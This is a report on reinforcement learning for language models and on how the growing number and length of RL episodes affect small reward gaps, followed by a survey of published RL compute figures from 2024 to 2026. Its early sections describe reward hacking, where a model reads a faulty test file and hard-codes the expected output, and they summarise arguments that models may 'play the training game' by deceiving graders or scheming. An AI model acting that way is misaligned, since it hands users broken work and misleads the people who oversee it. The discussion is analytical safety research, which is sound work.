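# Growth in the number and length of reinforcement learning episodes, and its effect on small reward gaps

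## How reinforcement learning rewards a model, and where a reward gap comes from

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

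Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including web pages, books and code. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it learns to continue documents, not to answer questions or fix bugs. The later stages are called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and then move to reinforcement learning (RL).

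In RL, a model attempts a task without being given the answer. A grader (usually a program or another model, sometimes a person) gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score. It can be a short reply to a maths problem, or a long session in which the model opens files, edits code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. RL appeals to developers because the model can find methods that no one demonstrated, though these can include methods that no one wanted.

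### One training step

Take a coding task. The prompt describes a function, and the grader is a set of automatic tests that gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In a common form of RL, the software samples a group of episodes for this one prompt, say eight. Because it draws the tokens at random, the eight attempts differ. Suppose two of them pass. The group's average reward is then 0.25, and each episode's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

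$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The two passing episodes get an advantage of +0.75 and the six failing ones get −0.25. The software then changes the weights θ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model, given the prompt x, writes exactly the tokens of episode i. In words: for an episode with a positive advantage, make every token the model wrote in it a little more likely in that context, and for an episode with a negative advantage, a little less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. (Many algorithms also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which matters for small gaps and has a later section to itself.) A real training step does this for many prompts at once. The slightly changed model then produces the episodes for the next step.

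The model learns only from groups of episodes that differ in score. If all eight episodes pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

The formula also contains no term for why an episode scored well. An outcome reward is a single score for the end result, so it equally reinforces the clever line of code, the pointless detour before it, and any reasoning that came first. If the solution passes, the model's reasoning becomes more likely, whether it wrote "the user wants this to handle negative numbers" or "the tests probably only check positive numbers".

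### A gap of two per cent

A grader can be slightly wrong. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that rounds halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3, but the tests' expected values came from Python's built-in rounding, which turns 2.5 into 2. A correct solution then fails. However, the test file is in the same folder, and a model that reads it can add a line that returns 2 whenever the input is 2.5. That solution passes the tests but leaves the user with a broken function.

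Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the coding tasks in a training run have a flaw of this sort. One model always writes what the prompt asks for. Another does the same on the sound tasks but takes the shortcut on the flawed ones. If both solve 70 per cent of the sound tasks, their average rewards are as follows.

| | Share of tasks | Honest solution | Shortcut where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
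| Sound tests | 98% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Faulty tests | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward per episode | | 0.686 | 0.706 |

The reward gap, written Δ, is the difference in average reward per episode between two ways of behaving. Here it is 0.02. It equals the share of faulty tasks multiplied by the extra reward the shortcut earns on each one, so the 70 per cent does not affect it.

The average gap of 0.02 comes entirely from the 2 per cent of tasks that are faulty. On the other 98 per cent, the two ways of behaving earn the same reward, so there is no pressure toward either. On a faulty task where one episode in eight takes the shortcut, that episode gets an advantage of +0.875 and the seven others get −0.125 each, including any that a human reviewer would have called correct. If none of the eight takes it, all eight fail, their advantages are zero, and the group has no effect on the model. A model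 that tries the shortcut once in a thousand attempts will produce no example of it in more than 99 per cent of such groups. A small gap can therefore exist in the grader for a long time without affecting the model, and then have a strong effect.

The gain also depends heavily on the second model doing exactly the same on the sound tasks, which requires it to tell faulty tests from sound ones without extra effort or mistakes. If it wrongly took the shortcut on 3 in every 100 of the sound tasks it would otherwise have solved, and failed them as a result, it would lose about 0.021 per episode, erasing the whole gain.

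### Two kinds of model

The honest model in the table represents what this report calls an intended-goal model, which pursues what its developers meant even where the grader rewards something else. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, reasons about what will be scored and acts to score well, whatever its ultimate reason for doing so.

The further reason can vary. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether advanced models would perform well in training in order to gain power later, compares a model that aims at the grading process to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. Just as the engineer may simply like good reviews or may want the raise, the model may value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith calls the model a schemer if it wants reward as a means to power for itself or for other AI systems. All of these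 models would special-case the rounding function, so they all collect the same Δ.

A model that never thinks about grading, and has only picked up a habit of fitting its code to whatever test file it finds, would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't reveal the model's motives. Carlsmith makes the general point that RL makes high-reward actions more likely, but what goals, if any, this creates inside the model remains an open question. His contrast class, the "training saint", doesn't settle the question either, because it pursues whatever the reward process in fact rewards. If that is passing these tests, including the faulty ones, a training saint also takes the shortcut, and it isn't an intended-goal model. A reward gap therefore favours a way of behaving, and it favours reward-seeking in particular only if the model comes to behave that way by reasoning about the grader.

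### The argument from imperfect rewards

The early form of the concern comes from Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company that trains one very capable model on a wide range of tasks, first by prediction and imitation and then by RL, with rewards based largely on human judgement. She assumes that the company races ahead and takes only the obvious safety measures. She argues that a model this capable would understand that it is in training, who grades it, and what those people tend to get wrong.

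The rest of the gap comes from the graders' mistakes. Where evaluators hold a false belief, a model that tells them the truth gets less reward than one that tells them what they already think. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward if it didn't mention heliocentrism. Evaluators also respond to charm, and they underrate harms that are slow, diffuse or unlikely. Each weakness lets a model score higher by knowingly going against what its developers want. Cotra calls it "playing the training game" when a model tries to look as good as possible to the graders and disregards their intent whenever it conflicts with reward.

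The obvious remedies are more careful evaluators, a wider range of training situations, and deliberate traps with penalties for bad behaviour. Cotra expects them to work on the bad behaviour that people can see and test for. But a model that plays the training game adapts to each remedy, behaving well in whatever looks like a trap while still looking for cases that the graders missed. A straightforwardly honest model can therefore match its score only if the training data contain no situation in which a model could realise that dishonesty would get a higher reward. The honest model can't score higher, because a model that plays the game can also be honest wherever honesty scores highest.

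One reply is that honesty might be simpler or more natural for a network to learn, so training would settle on it despite a slightly lower reward. Cotra considers this a fragile assumption, because it requires deep learning to be strong enough to produce a transformative system yet weak enough to settle on good behaviour that predictably earns less. She concedes that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) may fall short of the optimum in many odd ways, but sees no reason to expect those ways to favour honesty.

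The same logic applies to the rounding function with little change, and it seems right about which policy scores higher. But it would hold equally well for a Δ of 0.00002, and nobody would expect a gap that small to shape a model in a training run of ordinary length. To conclude that the higher-scoring policy will win, we also need to know how sensitive training is to small differences in reward.

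### How much of the advantage survives

Carlsmith calls a lack of this sensitivity "slack". A low-slack training process is like a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, while a high-slack one is like a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make money. If a kind of model would earn slightly less reward, that is a strong reason to expect training not to produce it when slack is low, but hardly a reason when slack is high. Carlsmith admits that he can't make the notion much more precise. In 2023 he guessed that RL had more slack than pretraining, and that developers could perhaps reduce the slack by training longer and on more data.

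He also doubts that the advantage comes without drawbacks. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that good scores now serve its goals later, and keep checking whether the time to act has come. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence, and it will often give up reward to do so. He gives a toy figure for the extra reasoning. If a network can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input, and deciding to aim at reward takes at least ten of them, the decision uses around 0.1 per cent of the computation that could have gone into the task.

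A loss of 0.1 per cent of computation would cancel a reward gain of Δ = 0.02 only if the model's score dropped by 20 percentage points for every 1 per cent of computation it gave up, which would be a very steep dependence. The loss looks more relevant where the gap is a hundred times smaller. It also applies to schemers, which have to reason from distant goals to present scores. A model that values reward for its own sake doesn't need that reasoning, though it still has to think about the grader.

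Carlsmith doesn't rely on the figure, noting that it may not apply to models that can reason in parallel, or that can remember a decision instead of making it again for every token. Overall he thinks the extra reasoning counts against schemers, but he is tempted to think its effect is "in the noise" compared with everything else that shapes a model, except perhaps early in training, when a weaker model has less capacity to spare. Developers could deliberately increase the disadvantage, for instance by putting models under time pressure or making them plan in text that people can read. Longer episodes reduce it if the model needs to deliberate only once. A hundred tokens of thought about the grader make up 10 per cent of a 1,000-token episode but 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-token one.

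A steady disadvantage can matter even when it is small, as another of Carlsmith's examples shows with invented numbers. Suppose that there are 2^100 possible goals that would lead to scheming for each one that would not. If every training step halves those odds in favour of the non-schemer, 100 steps make the odds even. Carlsmith finds this hopeful because the pressure might run against schemers, but the same arithmetic applies to the opposite pressure, which faulty graders supply. There is also no reason to think that a reward gap of 0.02 would halve the odds at each step, and its effect could be far smaller.

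The early arguments establish that a gap probably exists and which way it points, but not what effect it has. When Cotra and Carlsmith wrote, RL was a brief stage at the end of a language model's training, and it has grown a great deal since. The remaining questions are how many episodes developers now run, how long those episodes are, and how their number and length affect a Δ as small as 0.02.

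## RL compute as a share of pretraining, 2024 to 2026

Developers seldom publish how many episodes they ran, but some publish how much compute, or total calculation, the RL stage used. RL compute is roughly the number of episodes, times their average length in tokens, times the compute needed to generate and learn from one token. A published figure therefore limits only the combination of number and length. A company that doubles its RL compute may be running twice as many episodes, or the same number at twice the length.

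Companies report compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication), GPU-hours (one specialised chip running for an hour), dollars, or multiples of what an earlier model used. Pretraining is the usual yardstick because it used to take nearly all the compute in training a language model, and outsiders can estimate it fairly well from the size of the model and of its training data. The effect of a reward gap depends on the amount of RL, however much pretraining there was, so RL's share is only a rough guide to that effect. The share does help show whether RL is still the brief last stage that Cotra and Carlsmith had in mind.

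### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph of o1's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rising steadily as RL compute increased, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. A later version of the graph gives relative numbers, and Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the score rose from about 33 to 66 per cent over a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI has never published the absolute figures, so the amount of RL compute is still unknown.

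In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough to get huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, quotes the passage in a 2025 article on how far this kind of training could grow. Epoch couldn't tell whether the two small sums described actual models or were a general illustration, and it notes that Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies. But he knew what Anthropic was spending, so the remark is decent evidence that at least one leading developer still had a small RL stage at the start of 2025.

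The best-documented model from that time is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same month, with benchmark scores close to o1's. Ege Erdil, writing in Epoch's newsletter, estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. That is about 20 per cent of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from. A different way of counting, explained in the next section, gives about 4 per cent.

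Epoch uses R1 as a rough stand-in for o1 because the two perform alike, but o1 may have taken more or less compute to train. o1 is probably larger, judging by what it costs to run, and a larger model needs more compute for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also had fewer chips than OpenAI, and so more reason to save compute. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to train them with less compute.

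### Two very small RL stages

Other models with similar scores were trained with far less RL. NVIDIA disclosed that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released in April 2025, took 140,000 chip-hours on its H100s. Epoch estimated this at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. NVIDIA had built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL stage used under 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

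For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, from the same month, the estimate starts from the number of attempts. Microsoft reported 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch took an average length of 10,000 tokens from a graph in Microsoft's report, which gives about 460 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 FLOP for each weight in the model and each token:

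$$6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.6 \times 10^{8}) \approx 4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is less than 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. The average length is a guess based on the middle of a graph, but the share would still be tiny if the average were three times as long.

These shares are lower than R1's partly because the RL runs were smaller and partly because the base models took more compute to pretrain. Llama-Nemotron's RL stage used about a quarter as much compute as R1's, but its share is some fifty times smaller because Meta had used about thirteen times as much compute for pretraining as DeepSeek had.

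Before RL, both models also had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, mainly DeepSeek-R1 for NVIDIA's model and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's. They therefore started RL with much of the skill that RL had already produced in those other models. Llama-Nemotron could also have learned, by imitation, a shortcut that RL had strengthened in R1, and NVIDIA's figure of 140,000 hours would not include the RL responsible. Epoch concludes more narrowly that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how much RL a model has had, and that neither model is much of a guide to frontier models.

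### The chart that compares o1 and o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had scaled up RL as it had scaled up pretraining for earlier models, and had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Inference-time reasoning is the thinking a trained model does when someone uses it. A chart in the accompanying video plotted AIME scores against compute, with the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute the axis measured.

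Epoch argues that the chart's axis must show compute for the RL stage. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scores around 25 per cent on AIME. Leading models without this training struggled with AIME until late 2024, and a model with one ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would hardly be able to attempt it. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from models that had barely started pretraining, which makes no sense. The wording of the announcement also fits Epoch's reading.

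The chart covers a factor of 10,000, and Ord measures the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over that range. Most of the range is o1's progress during its own training. Any training run starts from nothing, so a curve that begins early enough can cover any number of factors of ten. Only the last factor of ten, over about four months, is growth from one released model to the next.

The estimate of o3's RL compute as a share of pretraining depends on how much RL compute o1 used. Ord gives an illustration where RL used 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10 per cent for o3, with pretraining at around 10²⁵ FLOP. If o1 had instead used as much RL compute as Epoch estimates for R1, o3 would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60 per cent. Ord writes that most observers believe the true amount was much less than the pretraining compute, which favours the lower figure, but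 OpenAI hasn't published anything that rules out the higher one.

The growth in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5 is even less clear. GPT-5, released in August 2025, matches o3's results on two benchmarks with about a third of the tokens, the same saving that o3 made over o1. Ord considers this consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, but better training data or algorithms would explain it equally well. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, claimed in 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL compute alone accounted for OpenAI's gains over 18 months. If RL compute did grow tenfold and the pretrained model stayed the same, RL compute as a share of pretraining also grew tenfold, from Ord's illustrative 10 per cent for o3 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Yet in November 2025 Ord doubted that OpenAI had quite reached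 that level. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and it may well be the 10 per cent, which Ord never offered as an estimate.

If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would soon catch up with pretraining compute everywhere. Epoch's 2025 article estimated that if the largest RL runs were near R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs of any kind were a little above 10²⁶, the gap was just over two orders of magnitude. RL would close it in seven to eleven months, or somewhat longer because the largest runs were also growing, by about four times a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total compute. Epoch expected the two to converge by 2026, unless developers ran short of suitable training problems.

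### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to claim rough parity between RL and pretraining compute, when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. According to its launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over an order of magnitude more compute than before. xAI also said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made the training six times as compute-efficient.

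The page has a chart that plots accuracy against compute on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It separates results without tools, with tools, and with extra computation at the time of answering, but it doesn't divide the compute between pretraining and RL. People usually have in mind a different chart, from the launch video, in which bars for successive generations of Grok show pretraining in white and RL in orange. Ord reads the last bar as suggesting that RL compute had reached the size of pretraining compute.

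That is weaker than a figure in a technical report. The written phrase "at pretraining scale" is also ambiguous, since it could describe the number of chips running at once rather than the total compute. Other statements from the launch do little to clarify it. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reported the company's claim as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, its previous model. The trade publication R&D World reported that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model, though he is unlikely to have known his rivals' figures. It also quoted Musk as saying that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4.

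If the bars are right and Grok 3 and Grok 4 used similar amounts of pretraining compute, Musk's second tenfold increase can't refer to total training compute. With pretraining counted as 1 for each model, Grok 4's RL is also 1, for a total of 2, and Grok 3's RL is 0.1, for a total of 1.1, so the total less than doubled. The increase could refer to RL alone, in which case Grok 3's RL compute would have been about 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. This is probably the best way to reconcile the statements, though xAI hasn't confirmed it.

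Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but warns that this relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. If half of the money went on RL, that would be around $245 million. Six months earlier, Amodei had predicted spending in the hundreds of millions. The $245 million figure assumes that the bars mean what they appear to mean and that they measure something close to cost.

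Scaling up RL adds much more to total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Ord calculates that going from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 10 per cent raises the total by less than a tenth. If pretraining is 1 unit, a tenfold increase in RL from parity raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

### DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". The company presents this as a large share. It lists underinvestment in post-training among the main reasons openly released models had fallen behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and offers its own budget as part of the remedy.

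The figure is for all of DeepSeek's post-training. The company first used large-scale RL to train specialist models from the same base, each for a field such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which learned from it by imitation. Finally, DeepSeek ran thousands of steps of RL on this model, combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. If the budget covers all of this, some of it went to episodes that shaped the released model only indirectly, through the data the specialists generated.

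It is hard to infer a trend from the new figure and the estimates for R1. If R1's share was 20 per cent, a figure just above 10 would mean that DeepSeek had cut its RL effort roughly in half, in a report mainly about how much the company had increased it. If R1's share was 4 per cent, the new figure would mean that the share had more than doubled, which fits the report much better. DeepSeek most likely counted cost in a way that doesn't match Epoch's count of arithmetic operations.

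### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has published the highest shares. On 9 February 2026, it announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining that model. Cursor stated this explicitly in writing, so it isn't subject to the doubt that surrounds xAI's bars. Because the base model stayed the same, we can also roughly estimate Composer 1's share. If nearly all the post-training was RL in both cases, Composer 1's RL used about 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining, or more, since 20 times 5 per cent is 100 per cent.

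The base model's size affects this ratio as it did for Llama-Nemotron, but in the opposite direction. A company that starts from a modest pretrained model needs much less RL compute to match its pretraining compute than one that starts from the largest models. Composer 1.5 was also built for a narrow purpose. Most of what distinguished it came from RL on coding tasks, while a general assistant depends more on broad knowledge from pretraining.

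Composer 2 followed in March 2026 on a different base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Cursor's product page attributes 85 per cent of the compute to "additional training and RL", which is nearly six times the base model's share.

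Both figures include more than RL. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. The first is continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The second is RL. Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same RL run. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward.

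Cursor's part of the compute for Composer 2.5 is 85 per cent, and the rest is Moonshot's. RL would therefore need to be at least 59 per cent of Cursor's part to make up more than half of the total. For Composer 2 the threshold is 67 per cent. RL may well have passed both thresholds, because Cursor describes it as large-scale and trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks (tasks generated for training) as Composer 2. But the published percentages are also consistent with Cursor splitting its compute evenly between pretraining and RL. In that case, RL compute would be about three-quarters of all pretraining compute for Composer 2.5, and three-fifths for Composer 2.

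RL's share of compute could fall again with the next model. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor writes that it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. A company that builds its own base model has to do all the pretraining itself, so RL compute would also have to grow about tenfold to keep the same share.

### MiMo-V2.6

The most recent disclosure, from October 2026, is in dollars. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on RL for the Pro version of its model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash version. Generating the episodes took 43.8 per cent of the Pro version's cost, updating the weights took 43.5 per cent, and grading took the remaining 12.7 per cent. Xiaomi does the grading partly with AI agents that compare the attempts in a group. Few developers are this specific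 about what their RL compute includes.

Xiaomi gives the pretraining in tokens, 30 trillion for Pro and 48 trillion for Flash, so RL's share of pretraining compute has to be estimated, which the next section does. The dollar amounts for RL are close to the sums that Amodei called small in January 2025 and to Epoch's $1 million figure for R1. They are around a hundredth of what Grok 4's RL would have cost if it accounted for half of Epoch's estimate for that model. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. RL at the largest companies may have grown enormously in absolute terms, but a capable developer could still run a substantial RL stage in 2026 for a few million dollars.

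### The record so far

The table lists the figures in order of release. If a company reported the compute it added as a share of the total, the fourth column converts that figure to a share of the base model's compute.

| Model | Date | RL compute, as reported | Share of pretraining | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Sept 2024 | Graph without absolute figures | Not published | OpenAI, as described by Ord |
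| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% (about 4% on another count) | Epoch AI, estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Apr 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% | NVIDIA for the hours; Epoch AI for the share |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Ten times o1 | Not published | OpenAI; Epoch AI's reading of the chart |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Apr 2025 | 90 steps, about 460 million tokens | Under 0.01% | Microsoft for the steps; Epoch AI for the rest |
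| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | About 100%, from bars in a video | xAI; Ord's reading of the bars |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Post-training budget only | Over 10%, all post-training | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | Feb 2026 | RL scaled 20 times further than Composer 1 | Over 100%, all post-training | Cursor |
| Composer 2 | Mar 2026 | About three-quarters of total compute, with continued pretraining | About 300% of the base model, RL share unknown | Cursor's Lee Robinson, in eWeek |
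| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of total compute, with continued pretraining | About 570% of the base model, RL share unknown | Cursor |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Oct 2026 | $2.6 million (Pro), $0.9 million (Flash) | Not given in dollars | Xiaomi |

DeepSeek, Cursor and Xiaomi disclosed their own figures in writing. xAI disclosed the phrase and the bars, but outsiders supplied the percentage. The three shares from early 2025 are Epoch's estimates, two of them based on numbers published by NVIDIA and Microsoft. None of these figures has been independently audited, and companies like to advertise how much they have scaled up, so the xAI and Cursor figures call for some caution. This concern applies less to DeepSeek, because its 10 per cent is unimpressive next to xAI's claim.

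The largest developers are mostly absent from the table. OpenAI has published multiples and curves without units. Anthropic and Google have published no RL compute figure for any model, and the closest either has come is Amodei's remark. Ord thought in late 2025 that all three were probably using nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but he had no internal figures from them. The table also has no row for Moonshot, Zhipu, Meta or Mistral, and none for NVIDIA or Microsoft after April 2025. All six use RL, but no share for their recent models is publicly known.

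Researchers who study RL scaling rely on the same few sources. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues opened their presentation of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* at a 2026 machine learning conference by claiming that RL was becoming the new frontier for scaling. The slide with this claim cites Epoch's article and xAI's launch page.

Stock market filings may provide better numbers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu used filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which disclosed their total spending on compute for research and development. They compared these totals with estimates for the released models and found that final training runs made up about 23 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI in 2024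 was about 10 per cent, or $500 million out of $5 billion. The RL stage of o1 was presumably part of that $500 million, which is a very loose upper limit on its cost. Denain and Wu hope for more data when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public, but if those filings also give only research and development totals, the split between pretraining and RL will still have to be estimated by outsiders.

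## How close to parity RL compute is, and why the figures are hard to compare

The shares in the table are hard to compare because they are ratios of different quantities. The numerator may be one RL run, all the RL behind a model, or everything after pretraining. The denominator may be the company's own pretraining or that of a base model from elsewhere. Both may be measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars. The two published shares for DeepSeek-R1 differ by a factor of five, and DeepSeek has disclosed enough to show why.

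### Two shares for DeepSeek-R1

The lower share, 3.75 per cent, comes from Khatri and colleagues, who divide RL GPU-hours by pretraining GPU-hours. They count the RL used to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor to R1 that DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, this training used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip.

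The higher share, about 20 per cent, divides FLOP by FLOP. Ege Erdil calculated the RL part in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, before DeepSeek had said how many episodes it sampled per training step. He borrowed the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, or 65,536 episodes per step. From the report's graphs he took about 8,000 steps and an average length of 4,000 tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and he allowed 8 FLOP per weight and token to cover both writing the episodes and learning from them:

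$$8 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (8{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}000) \approx 6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Erdil named the number of episodes per step as his largest uncertainty and thought the total could well be twice too high. A later version of DeepSeek's report gives the number as 512, from 32 questions with 16 attempts each, over 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million episodes in the whole run, where Erdil's assumptions imply 524 million. With the reported numbers, his formula gives

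$$8 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (10{,}400 \times 512 \times 4{,}000) \approx 6 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 0.2 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. The true average length was probably above 4,000 tokens, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in the run and the responses suddenly became longer. But even an average of 10,000 tokens would only bring the share to about half a per cent.

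The FLOP share was therefore about a hundred times too high, and the corrected share is well below 3.75 per cent. The rest of the difference arises because GPU-hours include the time chips spend waiting. Chips wait a lot during RL because the model generates each episode one token at a time, and a few very long episodes can hold up a batch. V3's pretraining used about 23 per cent of its chips' top speed. If R1-Zero's RL took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, it used only about 1 per cent. Denain and Wu also assume that RL uses chips less fully. They put pretraining at 15 to 35 per cent of top speed, and RL at 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

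Erdil considered whether low utilisation could make RL much more expensive than expected from its FLOP count, but he thought even 5 per cent utilisation was unrealistically low. He overestimated the arithmetic about a hundredfold and the chips' efficiency about twentyfold. These errors largely cancelled out, so his cost estimate of $1 million is only five times the $202,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero.

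| RL counted | Unit | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GPU-hours | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero and R1 | GPU-hours | 5.3% |
| R1-Zero, with Erdil's 65,536 episodes per step | FLOP | About 20% |
| R1-Zero, with DeepSeek's 512 episodes per step | FLOP | About 0.2% |

The correction also changes any estimate that uses R1 as a stand-in for OpenAI's models. With the corrected figure, o3 would have used 0.6 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, not 60 per cent. OpenAI may have run a far larger RL stage than DeepSeek did, so the true share could be anywhere between the two, but the main argument for 60 per cent no longer holds.

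Both published shares are for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek trained the released R1 by starting again from the V3 base model, using another 41,000 GPU-hours. Before the last RL stage, it returned to the base model once more and fine-tuned it on examples written by an intermediate model. Of the RL stages, only the last, which ran for 1,700 steps, directly updated the weights that DeepSeek released. R1 could therefore have picked up a shortcut from the earlier models only by imitation, as Llama-Nemotron could from R1. DeepSeek kept only the reasoning examples with correct answers, but examples with a shortcut that fools the check would pass this filter.

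### What an RL budget pays for

Reported costs depend on what a company counts. Of the $2.6 million Xiaomi reports for the Pro version of *MiMo-V2.6*, about $1.14 million went on generating episodes, $1.13 million on updating the weights and $0.33 million on grading. A company that counted only the updates would report less than half the total.

Counting FLOP would give different proportions again. By the usual rule of thumb, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it takes 6. If the model learns once from every token it writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, yet at Xiaomi writing cost slightly more than learning.

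Grading was a very small part of R1-Zero's budget, because DeepSeek used simple rules that compared answers with a key or ran test cases. Xiaomi, which grades partly with AI agents, spent more on grading alone than the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together. Spending more on grading adds no episodes, though it may shrink the reward gap if the agents catch shortcuts that a test would miss.

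Xiaomi also pays to generate some episodes that have no effect on the model, because it discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Before training starts, a coding agent attempts each candidate coding task four times, and a second agent checks whether the tests scored those attempts fairly. The three-part breakdown has no item for this screening, so the full cost of RL was probably higher than $2.6 million.

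### An estimate for MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi gives the cost of RL in dollars but not the cost of pretraining, which has to come from the size of the model and its training data. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has just over a trillion weights but uses only 42 billion for any one token, and the rule of thumb counts only those:

$$6 \times (42 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

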